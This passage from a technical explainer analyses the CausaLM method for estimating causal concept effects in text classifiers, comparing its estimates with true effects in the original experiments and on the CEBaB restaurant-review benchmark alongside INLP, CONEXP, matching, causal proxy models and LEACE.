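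The topics experiment shows that the gain in accuracy is only loosely connected to how clearly a concept was forgotten. Topics had by far the largest gain, about 16 points, but were among the less clearly forgotten concepts according to the probes. The correlation between topic and label was also the weakest of the four, at only 0.127. A correlation that weak seems unlikely to explain why the original classifier reached only 58.4%, not far above guessing, so something else in the training may have contributed.

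### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh probe predicts the treated concept, even among texts with the same control value | The encoder has not fully forgotten the concept | Try a higher λ or several adversaries, then repeat all the probes |
| A probe predicts the treated concept overall, but not among texts with the same control value | The probe is reading the control | Keep the control, and report the results for each group |
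| A probe scores well below chance | The vectors still carry the concept in reversed form | Treat the result as a leak |
| Accuracy on a control falls much further than under plain fine-tuning | The encoder has lost too much | Lower λ or give the control task more weight |
| Forgetting an unrelated concept produces a similar estimate | General damage or training noise | Do not attribute the estimate to the treated concept |
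| The probes fail, but accuracy on balanced data does not improve | The original classifier made little use of the concept, or the probes missed a leak | Try other kinds of probe, and compare the estimate with the noise floor |

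## How close the estimates came in the original experiments

Probes can show that an encoder still represents a concept, but checking the size of an estimated effect requires counterfactual texts. Feder and colleagues generated such texts automatically for adjectives, gender and race, and used them to measure the true effects. They had no counterfactual texts for topics, so they looked for indirect signs that those estimates made sense.

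### Reviews without their adjectives

The reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films. Reviews with more than three stars count as positive, and those with fewer than three as negative. The paper describes a collection of 10,000 reviews, 2,000 from each of these five categories, but the training, development and test sets for the adjectives experiments total 58,000. This matches the 8,000 product reviews plus all 50,000 film reviews in the source collection, so the results for adjectives probably come mostly from film reviews.

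A program tagged each word's part of speech and deleted the adjectives. This works for "It's a lovely table", but "The acting was terrible" becomes "The acting was". The classifier may then react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing adjective. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may sometimes damage the grammar.

The true effect in these experiments is defined as the effect of deleting the adjectives, which also measures only the influence of the words themselves, as the original paper notes in a footnote. Toker and colleagues later raised a similar objection to tests based on human-edited reviews, which they think measure how well a method mimics human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. An estimate that agrees with the effect of deletion is therefore good evidence about the influence of the adjectives themselves, but weaker evidence about the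 influence of the tone they help convey.

### Sentences with swapped names

For gender and race, the starting point was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad created for *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They wanted to know whether sentiment programs score sentences differently depending on the race or gender of the person mentioned. Their corpus has 8,640 short sentences built from eleven templates. (The CausaLM paper gives this figure in its main text but 9,840 in an appendix.)

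Feder and colleagues expanded the Equity Evaluation Corpus into the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and raises the median sentence length from 6 words to 14. The classifier has to label each sentence's mood as anger, sadness, fear or joy. With short template sentences, it could memorize which emotion word goes with which mood. To make this harder, they included ambiguous emotion words and added details such as places, times and relatives. They also added filler sentences, some of which appear more often with one mood than with the others, to give the classifier further clues.

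Each sentence has one counterfactual version for gender and one for race. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym" for gender, and "Nia feels excited as she walks to the gym" for race. The program picks the new name at random from a list, so each swap changes both the individual name and the group. The individual name probably matters little, because changing both in the race swap changed the predictions by only 0.014 in the balanced data.

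### Three versions of each data set

To test the method on classifiers that rely on a concept to different degrees, Feder and colleagues made balanced, gentle and aggressive versions of each data set, in which the concept is increasingly correlated with the label.

For adjectives, the balanced version contains all the reviews. The gentle version ranks the reviews by their ratio of adjectives to other words and leaves out the negative reviews in the top half. The aggressive version also leaves out the positive reviews in the bottom half. The correlation between this ratio and a positive label is 0.056 in the balanced version, 0.400 in the gentle version and 0.760 in the aggressive version. In the aggressive version, a classifier could get nearly every label right just by measuring how common adjectives are.

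For gender and race, the original experiments changed how often each group's names appear with each mood. The paper reports a correlation of 0.245 for the aggressive gender data, which understates how much gender reveals about mood. Female names appear in 90% of joyful sentences and 10% of the others, so if the four moods were equally common, the correlation between having a female name and being joyful would be about 0.76.

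### True effects and estimates

| Concept | Version | True effect | TReATE | Difference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | −0.012 | −3% |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | −0.025 | −7% |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | −0.031 | −5% |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | +0.039 | +45% |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | +0.022 | +19% |
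| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | +0.031 | +15% |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | +0.032 | +229% |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | +0.013 | +48% |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | −0.013 | −4% |

The estimates are off by 0.024 on average and by at most 0.039, on a scale that runs to 2. They also rank the nine experiments correctly, except that they reverse the two smallest effects. This is accurate enough to tell whether this kind of classifier relies more on adjectives or on gender.

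The relative errors are much larger when the true effect is small. In the balanced data, the estimate for race is more than three times the true value. From the balanced to the gentle version, the true effect of race nearly doubles, but the estimate falls slightly. A noise floor would produce errors like these, and they mean the method can't reliably distinguish a slight bias in a classifier from none.

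Most of the errors are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test texts. In six of the nine experiments, the published confidence interval for the estimate does not overlap the one for the true effect. The errors also follow a pattern, since all three estimates for adjectives are too low and all three for gender are too high.

The true effect of adjectives is slightly lower in the gentle version than in the balanced one. Feder and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaker correlation did not make the classifier rely more on adjectives. But they also removed the most adjective-heavy negative reviews from the gentle test set. That left fewer adjectives to delete, so the average effect could fall even if the classifier did rely on them more.

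### Removal should have less effect than switching

The estimate measures the effect of removing a concept. The true effect is also measured by removal for adjectives, but by switching the concept for gender and race. In a balanced test set, removing a concept should have only half the effect of switching it, unless the predictions without the concept fall outside the range between the predictions for the two versions of a sentence.

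The limit is higher when the test set is skewed. In the aggressive version, about 90% of sentences have a name from the group that is more common for their mood. Removal has the largest effect if it moves the prediction for each of those sentences to the prediction for the less common group. Predictions for the other 10% then do not change, so removal has at most 90% of the effect of switching. 90% is also a safe upper limit for the gentle version.

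| Concept | Version | Effect of switching | Limit for removal | TReATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.135 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.189 | 0.241 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.311 | 0.332 |

All six estimates are above the limit. Either many predictions fell outside the range between the two versions, or the two classifiers differed for reasons unrelated to the concept. Either way, the close match with the effect of switching is partly luck, because something raised the estimates by roughly the difference between the effects of removal and switching. The results for adjectives are better evidence for the method because they compare removal with removal.

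### The correlational baselines

Feder and colleagues compared TReATE with two correlational measures, CONEXP and TPR-GAP, and with INLP for gender and race.

| Concept | Version | True effect | CONEXP | INLP | TPR-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.010 | – | 0.057 |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.094 | – | 0.074 |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.126 | – | 0.012 |
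| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.313 | 0.003 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.076 | 0.331 | 0.014 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.057 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.080 | 0.591 | 0.002 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.621 | 0.012 |
| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.190 | 0.650 | 0.049 |

CONEXP is well below the true effect in most rows, and Feder and colleagues conclude that it cannot approximate the effect in any of the experiments. Part of the shortfall occurs because opposite changes cancel in CONEXP but not in the true effect.

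The result for gender in the aggressive version is puzzling for another reason. The published CONEXP is only 0.057, although the classifier was right 92.4% of the time even on balanced sentences. A classifier that always recognized the mood would have a much higher CONEXP. If the four moods were equally common, 75% of the sentences with female names and about 4% of those with male names would be joyful. Such a classifier would give "joy" an average probability 0.71 higher for the female sentences and the other moods a combined probability 0.71 lower, so CONEXP would be about 1.43.

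The CONEXP estimate of 0.057 is poor evidence that confounding misleads correlational methods, whichever sentences Feder and colleagues used. If they calculated it on sentences with the added correlation, it is far too low to be right. If they used sentences without that correlation, as they may have, gender would have no confounder in the comparison, and cancellation would be the main reason the estimate fell below the true effect of 0.210.

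The CONEXP value for race in the balanced version may be a misprint. Both the preprint and the journal version give it as 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.014, which runs backwards and does not contain 0.08. A value of 0.008 with an interval from 0.002 to 0.014 would make sense, and it would be closer to the true effect than TReATE is. However, according to the text, this experiment is one of two in which CONEXP was too high, which fits 0.08. The interval for TReATE in the gentle race experiment also runs backwards, from 0.048 to 0.032, but its ends seem to have been swapped.

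TPR-GAP compares accuracy instead of probabilities. For each class, it takes the share of texts that the classifier gets right when the concept is present, subtracts the share when it is absent, and adds up the sizes of these differences. If swapping a name lowers the probability of the right mood from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction is still right and TPR-GAP does not change. Feder and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot be compared directly with the other columns, and that it rises with the true effect only for race.

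The low TPR-GAP for gender in the aggressive version is hard to reconcile with the results on bias. Forgetting gender raised this classifier's accuracy on balanced sentences from 92.4% to 97.1%. If the original errors came from relying on gender, they should have been mainly in sentences about joyful men and about women in other moods. Accuracy within each mood would then differ between men and women by much more than the reported 0.003.

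### Why INLP came out so high

INLP gives estimates far above the true effects. It also ranks race above gender in the balanced data, although the true effect of gender is six times as large. Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be because INLP does not use control concepts.

That explanation cannot account for much of the excess in the balanced race experiment. The control concept there is gender, and switching gender changed the predictions by only 0.086, so losing gender along with race could hardly raise the estimate from 0.014 to 0.591. INLP may have damaged other information in the vectors, but in that case preserving gender would not have solved the problem.

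The comparison also changed the classifier. The original classifier uses the vectors for all the words in a sentence. For INLP, Feder and colleagues used only the vector for a marker that BERT places at the start of each text, and replaced the usual head with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Classifiers this different would disagree on many sentences even if the concept had not been removed. That could explain why INLP's estimate for gender exceeds the true effect by nearly the same amount in all three versions (0.227, 0.218 and 0.227). The gap for race varies more, from 0.305 to 0.594.

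*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) later extended the corpus with more varied templates, a third racial group and a neutral mood, and trained logistic regression on the same single BERT vector. In its balanced data, switching the gender of the name changed the classifier's predictions by 0.159, or 0.318 on CausaLM's scale, which is twice as wide. This is nearly four times the effect in the original experiment. The sentences were different too, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

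A fair test of INLP would train logistic regression on the unaltered vector and measure how far its predictions move after INLP removes the concept. The CausaLM paper does not report this comparison, so we can't tell from the published figures how much worse INLP is than adversarial training.

### Topics, where no true effect is available

Changing a review's topic would mean rewriting the review, so Feder and colleagues instead looked at where the estimated effect was largest. They trained one encoder to forget the topic most associated with books and another to forget the topic most associated with films, then estimated each topic's effect separately for each of the five kinds of review. The table also gives the topic's average share of the text in each kind.

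| Topic | Kind of review | Average share | Balanced | Gentle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book topic | Books | 0.311 | 0.131 | 0.207 | 0.656 |
| Book topic | DVDs | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Book topic | Electronics | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Book topic | Kitchen | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.137 |
| Book topic | Films | 0.010 | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.181 |
| Film topic | Books | 0.014 | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.315 |
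| Film topic | DVDs | 0.225 | 0.185 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| Film topic | Electronics | 0.003 | 0.140 | 0.204 | 0.272 |
| Film topic | Kitchen | 0.002 | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.267 |
| Film topic | Films | 0.281 | 0.207 | 0.260 | 0.605 |

The paper reports that the effect is highest for the kind of review associated with the topic, which is true in all six experiments. The peak moves from books to films when the treated topic changes, so unstable predictions for one kind of review do not explain it. The paper also says that the film topic has its lowest effects on electronics and kitchen reviews. That is true for the balanced and aggressive versions, but in the gentle version books tie with electronics for the lowest value.

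The sizes of the estimates are less convincing than their ranking. The film topic makes up 28% of the average film review and 0.2% of the average kitchen review. If the estimate measured only the effect of removing that topic, it should be close to zero for kitchen reviews. In the balanced version, the estimate for kitchen reviews is 0.147, about 70% of the estimate for film reviews.

A representation that has forgotten the film topic no longer shows whether a review is about films, so predictions for kitchen reviews could legitimately change if the classifier used the absence of film talk to predict the label. This is unlikely in the balanced version, where the correlation between topic and label is only 0.002. General changes to the encoder and noise from training are more likely causes, and the change for kitchen reviews can serve as a rough measure of their effect. The estimate for films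 exceeds this measure by only 0.060 in the balanced version but by 0.338 in the aggressive one, which suggests that the topic had a substantial effect mainly where it helped predict the label in the training data.

Two details of the topics experiments are also unclear. Feder and colleagues created the correlation by deleting negative reviews with little of the treated topic and, in the aggressive version, positive reviews with a lot of it. They say this linked the topic to positive reviews, but these deletions would link it to negative ones. The direction doesn't affect TReATE, which ignores signs. The words they list for the book topic begin with "boring", "long" and "time". Those words seem unlikely for a topic that makes up 31% of the average book review and about 1% of other reviews, so they may have marked the wrong topic in their list.

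### Individual texts and more natural sentences

The averages can be close even if the estimates for individual texts are wrong. Abraham and colleagues later tested the individual estimates directly. The published confidence intervals, which reflect the spread of the individual effects, suggest that many of the estimates were wrong. If Feder and colleagues used the same formula for the true effects and the estimates, a wider interval means that the effects vary more from text to text.

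For adjectives in the balanced version, the interval runs from 0.377 to 0.417 for the true effect and from 0.381 to 0.389 for the estimate. The true effects therefore vary about five times as much as the estimated ones, so the estimates must have left out much of the difference between reviews that depend heavily on adjectives and reviews that don't. For gender in the balanced version, the estimates vary nearly four times as much as the true effects.

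The sentences about people are also easier to handle than ordinary writing because they express gender only through a name and a few other words, such as pronouns. An article about a real person may reveal gender in many other details, so an encoder that can forget gender in template sentences may not be able to do so there. The paper does not describe setting aside any templates or names for the test, so the same ones may appear in both training and testing. Feder and colleagues call the corpus "still synthetic and somewhat unrealistic" and say that the field needs natural texts with precise counterfactual versions.

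Lemberger and Saillenfest show that the accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on the version of the data. Their method replaces the part of a vector that linearly predicts the concept with the part expected for another value of the concept. On the 0-to-2 scale, it estimated the effect of gender as 0.560 in their aggressive data, where the true effect was 0.450, and as 0.026 in the balanced data, where the true effect was 0.318.

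The estimate was expected to be near zero for a classifier with no gender bias. The true effect can still be large, because it counts every reaction to the swapped words, even if the reactions follow no pattern and cancel out across sentences. An analyst looking for systematic discrimination might therefore prefer the estimate of 0.026, while one who wants to know how much a swapped name can change individual predictions needs the true effect of 0.318.

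## How accurate the estimates are for individual texts

The original experiments compared only averages with the true effects. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues, including Amir Feder and Roi Reichart, who had worked on CausaLM, tested the individual estimates on BERT and three other classifiers of that period. CausaLM's estimates were only a little better than random ones and worse than those from a plain comparison of averages.

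### The edited restaurant reviews

The collection, called CEBaB, starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Paid workers wrote edited versions in which the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned, bringing the total to 15,089 texts.

Five workers then labeled the aspects of each text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label or rating counted if at least three of the five chose it. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editing goal. Workers agreed less often on the star ratings, with 88% of the texts receiving a majority rating.

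The test uses pairs of texts called edit pairs. The two texts in a pair come from the same original review and differ in the label of only one aspect. One of them may be the original, or both may be edits.

| Aspect | Bad and good | Bad and unmentioned | Good and unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |
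| Total | 3,841 | 2,966 | 2,961 |

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the difference between a classifier's outputs on the two texts of a pair. It has to be calculated from the classifier's outputs, not from human ratings, because a concept can affect the two differently. Changing the service from bad to good raised the human rating by 0.98 stars on average, but raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42.

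Abraham and colleagues kept all versions of a review in the same part of the data, so no classifier was trained on one version and tested on another. A classifier that saw several versions of a review in training could still learn the effect of each aspect directly, which would make the test unlike ordinary use. They therefore trained on only one version of each review, 1,755 texts in all. They also moved all versions of a review into the training part if any of them lacked a majority rating, so people mostly agreed on the ratings of the test reviews.

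### Measuring the error

The ICaCE-Error of an explanation method is its average distance from the measured effects:

ICaCE-Error = average over edit pairs of Dist(measured effect, estimated effect)

Each effect is a list with one signed change for each class, and Dist can be any of three distances. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores size. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The norm difference ignores direction and compares only the lengths of the two lists, where length is the square root of the summed squares. (CausaLM's own scale adds up absolute values instead, so its figures are not comparable with these.)

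Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for a review and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the edited version. The measured effect is (−0.4, 0, +0.4), with a length of 0.57. A method estimates it as (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2), with a length of 0.24. The three distances are:

L2 = √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.37

Cosine = 1 − (0.04 + 0 + 0.08) / (0.566 × 0.245) = 0.13

Norm difference = 0.57 − 0.24 = 0.32 (before rounding the lengths)

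The estimate has nearly the right direction but is less than half the right size. Other estimates of the same effect would score as follows.

| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| (−0.4, +0.4, 0) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (+0.4, 0, −0.4) | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.57 | undefined | 0.57 |

The last row helps in interpreting the results because a method that always predicts no change gets an L2 error and a norm difference that both equal the average length of the measured effects. The norm difference never exceeds the L2 error, and equals it only if the estimate is zero or points in exactly the right direction.

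Researchers have continued to use the measure. *MCCE* (2024), for example, compares a newer explanation method with several older ones by their ICaCE-Error.

### Results for BERT

These are the errors for a BERT classifier that predicts the number of stars, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
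| Random explainer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The random explainer takes the difference between two random lists of probabilities. Matching looks for a real review, written by someone else, that has the aspect values the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's output for it in place of the output for the edited review. S-Learner fits a small model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.

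CausaLM's estimates contain some information about the direction of a concept's effect, since their cosine distance is clearly below 1. They contain almost no information about the effect's size, because CausaLM scores about the same as the random explainer on size. Chance differences between training runs do not explain the gap between CausaLM and the better methods, because the standard deviations are at most 0.03.

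CONEXP beats CausaLM on all three measures, although it gives the same estimate for every review that undergoes the same change. In the original experiments, CONEXP was far less accurate than CausaLM. The results differ partly because those experiments compared CONEXP with averages of unsigned effects, while CEBaB keeps the signs.

Predicting no change for every text would have given a lower L2 error than CausaLM, and about the same as matching and INLP. This can be worked out from the scores of TCAV, the method that gave colour too much importance in the experiment with coloured bars. TCAV had an L2 error of 0.82, a direction error of 1.00 and a norm difference of 0.78. Since the L2 error and norm difference are almost equal and the direction is no better than chance, its estimates must have been close to zero. The measured effects must then have had an average length of about 0.8, which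 is the L2 error that predicting no change would give.

### Other classifiers and coarser ratings

Abraham and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa (which has BERT's design but a different training procedure), GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. They also merged the star ratings into three classes (negative, neutral and positive), and into two classes after leaving out three-star reviews. Each cell gives the L2 error, cosine distance and norm difference.

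| Classifier | Classes | CausaLM | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 | 0.86 / 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.61 / 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 5 | 0.90 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.60 / 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.59 / 0.41 |
| LSTM | 5 | 0.76 / 1.00 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.50 |
| BERT | 3 | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.61 / 0.42 |
| LSTM | 3 | 0.53 / 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.67 / 0.45 |
| BERT | 2 | 0.57 / 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.75 / 0.19 |
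| LSTM | 2 | 0.28 / 1.00 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.77 / 0.20 |

CausaLM's results for the LSTM match the pattern of a method that predicts no change. Its L2 error and norm difference are equal or nearly equal in all three LSTM rows, and its cosine distance is always 1.00. Its L2 error with three classes is therefore not a sign of accuracy, even though it is the lowest of all the methods tested. CausaLM works by altering a pretrained encoder, and only the LSTM's word vectors were pretrained, so the method had little to alter.

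With two classes, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so the direction of an estimate is either right (a cosine distance of 0) or wrong (2). CausaLM's average of 0.80 for BERT therefore means that it got the direction right for 60% of the pairs. Matching got about 63% right, CONEXP 68% and the random explainer about half.

CausaLM's estimates were also much too large for many reviews in this two-class test. TCAV's scores of 0.31, 1.00 and 0.30 imply that the measured effects had an average length of no more than about 0.3. An underestimate can't be off by more than the length of the effect, so underestimates can account for at most about 0.3 of CausaLM's norm difference of 0.56, and overestimates must account for the rest.

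### The missing target value

CausaLM can only remove a concept, so it gives the same estimate whatever the concept's new value is. Abraham and colleagues give this as a reason why matching and S-Learner, which use the new value, did better. In the whole collection, 3,841 of the 9,768 edit pairs (39%) switch an aspect between bad and good rather than remove it, and for noise the share is 71%. If the test counts each pair in both directions, another 30% of the comparisons start from a review that does not mention the aspect, so there is nothing to remove.

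Even a perfect removal method would make errors on the switches. Most would be errors in the size of the estimated change, but there can also be errors in its direction, because the cosine distance treats the five ratings as unrelated classes. If an edit moves the prediction from one star to five and the method estimates a move from one to three, the cosine distance is 0.5.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing value could explain most of CausaLM's trouble with direction in the two-class test. If CausaLM got 68% of the switches and removals right, as CONEXP did overall, and performed at chance on the 30% of comparisons that add an aspect, it would be right about 63% of the time, close to its actual 60%.

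CausaLM's inability to use the new value does not fully explain its five-class results. INLP can't use the new value either, yet its cosine distance was 0.59 for BERT and 0.58 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for CausaLM. INLP did not have this advantage for GPT-2, where its cosine distance was 1.00. But the BERT and RoBERTa results show that a method can estimate direction fairly well without being given the new value.

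### A second classifier

Abraham and colleagues also describe INLP as altering the vectors of the original model, whereas CausaLM trains an entirely new one. They suggest that "a tight connection to the original model may underlie success on CEBaB", but they did not run an experiment to test this.

Their settings may have made the connection looser than necessary. They describe the classifiers to be explained as fine-tuned language models, which normally means that the encoder's weights changed during training on the ratings. But they report that in the CausaLM runs they froze the encoder and trained only the head, for both the original and the counterfactual representation.

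This could mean that both classifiers in the estimate had frozen encoders, in which case CausaLM was explaining a different classifier from the one in the test. Or it could mean that only the counterfactual classifier did, in which case the estimate compares a strong classifier with a weaker one. Suppose the strong classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and the weaker one gives it 0.60. With two classes, the estimated effect would have a length of 0.55 even if the encoder had forgotten nothing. Such a gap could explain why so many of the estimates in the two-class test were too large.

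Later work shows that training a separate model does not in itself make the estimates inaccurate. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, started from a copy of the classifier and trained it to reproduce the original's outputs. They also trained it on pairs of reviews to predict what the original would output if one aspect of a review had a given new value. In one version, they indicated the change by adding a marker to the text. In the other, they replaced part of the model's internal vectors with the corresponding part from another review with that value. For BERT with five classes, the second version's errors were 0.45, 0.36 and 0.27, about half of CausaLM's or less.

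Wu and colleagues also replaced the vectors inside the original classifier itself, with no extra training. The estimates were still poor, with scores of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.76, even though this setup had the closest possible connection to the original and received information about the new value through the replacement. The extra data alone does not explain the proxy models' success, because adding the human edits to S-Learner's training data lowered its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73. The main difference seems to come from training the proxy models on how the original's outputs change, which CausaLM does not do.

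### Averages, λ and a short training run

Abraham and colleagues also note that CausaLM was designed to estimate average effects. They adapted it to individual texts by leaving out the averaging step. Errors that cancel out in an average still count in ICaCE-Error, so a method can estimate the average effect well even when its estimates for individual texts are poor.

It is unknown whether CausaLM estimates average effects accurately on these reviews. Abraham and colleagues also defined error measures for average effects but did not use them to compare the methods.

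The training to forget was also weaker than in the original experiments. Abraham and colleagues set λ to 0.1 instead of 1, which made the signal that trains the encoder to forget a tenth as strong. They trained for three epochs instead of five, in batches of 48 texts. If they used the same 1,755 reviews as for the classifiers, they made about 110 updates to the encoder's weights. In the balanced adjectives experiment, Feder and colleagues had 37,120 training reviews in batches of six, or about 31,000 updates. Abraham and colleagues also protected only one control concept, the one most correlated with the treated aspect, which left the other two aspects without a control task.

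With so little training, the encoder may have forgotten only a small part of the concept. They checked this for INLP and found that after four or five rounds of removal, a classifier could predict the concept no better than chance. They report no such check for the CausaLM runs. However, incomplete forgetting would usually make the estimates too small, so it can't explain the overly large ones in the two-class test.

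### An experiment to separate the explanations

CausaLM receives no target value, it uses a second classifier, and λ was 0.1. How much each of these contributed to the errors is unknown, because the published comparison did not vary any of them separately. The following steps would separate their effects, and the first two need no new training if the individual estimates are still available.

| Step | Result that would support the explanation |
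|---|---|
| Score removals, switches and additions separately | Missing target value: CausaLM is accurate on removals only |
| Average the signed estimates for each kind of change before comparing them with the measured effects | Built for averages: the averages are accurate even though the individual estimates are not |
| Repeat the training with λ at 0.1 and at 1, and for longer, with a new probe each time | Weak forgetting: the errors fall as the probes fail |
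| Train the new head to reproduce the original classifier's probabilities instead of the star ratings | Loose connection: the errors fall although the encoder is the same |
| Use an encoder with further training on the reviews but no forgetting task | Loose connection: the errors are about as large as CausaLM's |

The last step is the BERT-MLM control from the original experiments. The middle two changes are also worth trying together, because a head that closely follows the original may help only if the encoder has actually forgotten something.

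### How exact the human edits are

The edited review used as the true counterfactual in ICaCE-Error is one worker's guess at what the reviewer would have written, so Wu and colleagues call these texts approximate counterfactuals. Some edits are slight, while others replace most of the review. The distribution of the share of characters changed has peaks at about 28% and 77%.

In a random sample printed in the paper, some edits change more than the intended concept. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" counts as bad ambiance and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as unmentioned ambiance, because that is how most of the labelers read them. The edit reverses the opinion of the whole visit, and the rating goes from one star to five, although changing ambiance from bad to unmentioned raises the rating by only 0.91 stars on average. In another case, a worker turned a sentence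 that calls the place a hotel restaurant into one that calls it extremely loud, which added the noise but also removed the mention of the hotel.

The dataset has 176 double edits, in which two edited versions share an original review and an editing goal. In the 132 where both versions have a majority rating, the two ratings usually differ by at most one star. This is more reassuring for food than for noise, because one star is less than the effect of switching food from bad to good (1.84 stars) but more than the effect of the same switch for noise (0.72 stars) or of hiding a noise complaint (0.48 stars).

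These are human ratings, but the error measure depends on the classifier's outputs, so a more direct check would run the classifier on both versions and measure the L2 distance between its outputs. If each version is a random draw from the ways a worker might make the edit, the best possible estimate is the average output over all such versions. The expected squared error of that estimate, which is the lowest any explanation method can achieve, is half the expected squared distance between the outputs for two versions. A benchmark like the one by Toker and colleagues avoids relying on human editors because a structural causal model specifies the counterfactual.

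The published results do not use the double edits in this way, but the proxy models put an upper limit on the floor. They reached an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT, compared with 0.86 for CausaLM, so random differences in wording can't force the error above 0.45. However, the proxy models trained on edits by the same group of workers, and may have learned the workers' habits along with the effects of the aspects. Wu and colleagues also trained the version with the marker on pairs of separate reviews, matched by their aspect labels, instead of on human edits. Its L2 error was 0.63, still well below CausaLM's.

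## When to estimate the effect another way

CausaLM requires the encoder's weights, labels for the treated and control concepts, and a separate training run for each treated concept. Analysts who cannot meet these requirements can use other methods, as can those who need the direction of an effect, since CausaLM estimates only its size.

| What the analyst has | Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
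| The classifier's vectors and concept labels | Linear erasure: delete the directions that reveal the concept | A short calculation, or repeated training of small classifiers | It can't give the concept a new value |
| The same, plus a need for direction | Regression: switch the concept's value inside the vectors | A short calculation | It assumes a linear pattern |
| Pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and the means to train a model | Causal proxy model: train a copy to predict the output after an edit | A training run for each classifier | It needs thousands of pairs |
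| An interface to the classifier and a language model | Edited texts | One generated text per change | The edit may change other things |
| An interface to the classifier and a labelled collection of texts | Matching: find a real text with the other value | One search per change | A close match may not exist |

### Deleting directions from the vectors

Linear erasure works on vectors that the encoder has already computed. INLP begins by training a linear classifier, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. If w is the list of weights, INLP replaces each vector x with

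x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The weighted sum is then zero for every text, so this classifier can no longer tell the texts apart. Another linear classifier might still succeed with different weights. INLP therefore trains a new one, deletes its direction too, and continues until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

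LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces this loop with a single calculation. No linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess if every number in the vectors has zero covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, this means the texts with the concept and the texts without it have the same average vector. As Lemberger and Saillenfest explain, a projection can achieve this by deleting the directions in which the averages differ. There is one such direction for a concept with two values and at most two for a concept with three, out of 768 in a BERT vector. Several projections would work, and LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least.

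To estimate an effect, the analyst runs the classifier's own head on the original vector and on the vector with the concept erased, then subtracts one output from the other. This avoids the noise and the substitutes for the concept that a second head introduces in CausaLM. If the classifier's head is linear, traces of the concept that only a nonlinear classifier can find also matter less.

However, like CausaLM, erasure doesn't let the analyst set the concept to a new value. Once the averages are equal, the vector of a patient's complaint no longer indicates linearly whether the patient has a headache, but it doesn't become the vector of a patient without one.

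### Switching the value inside the vectors

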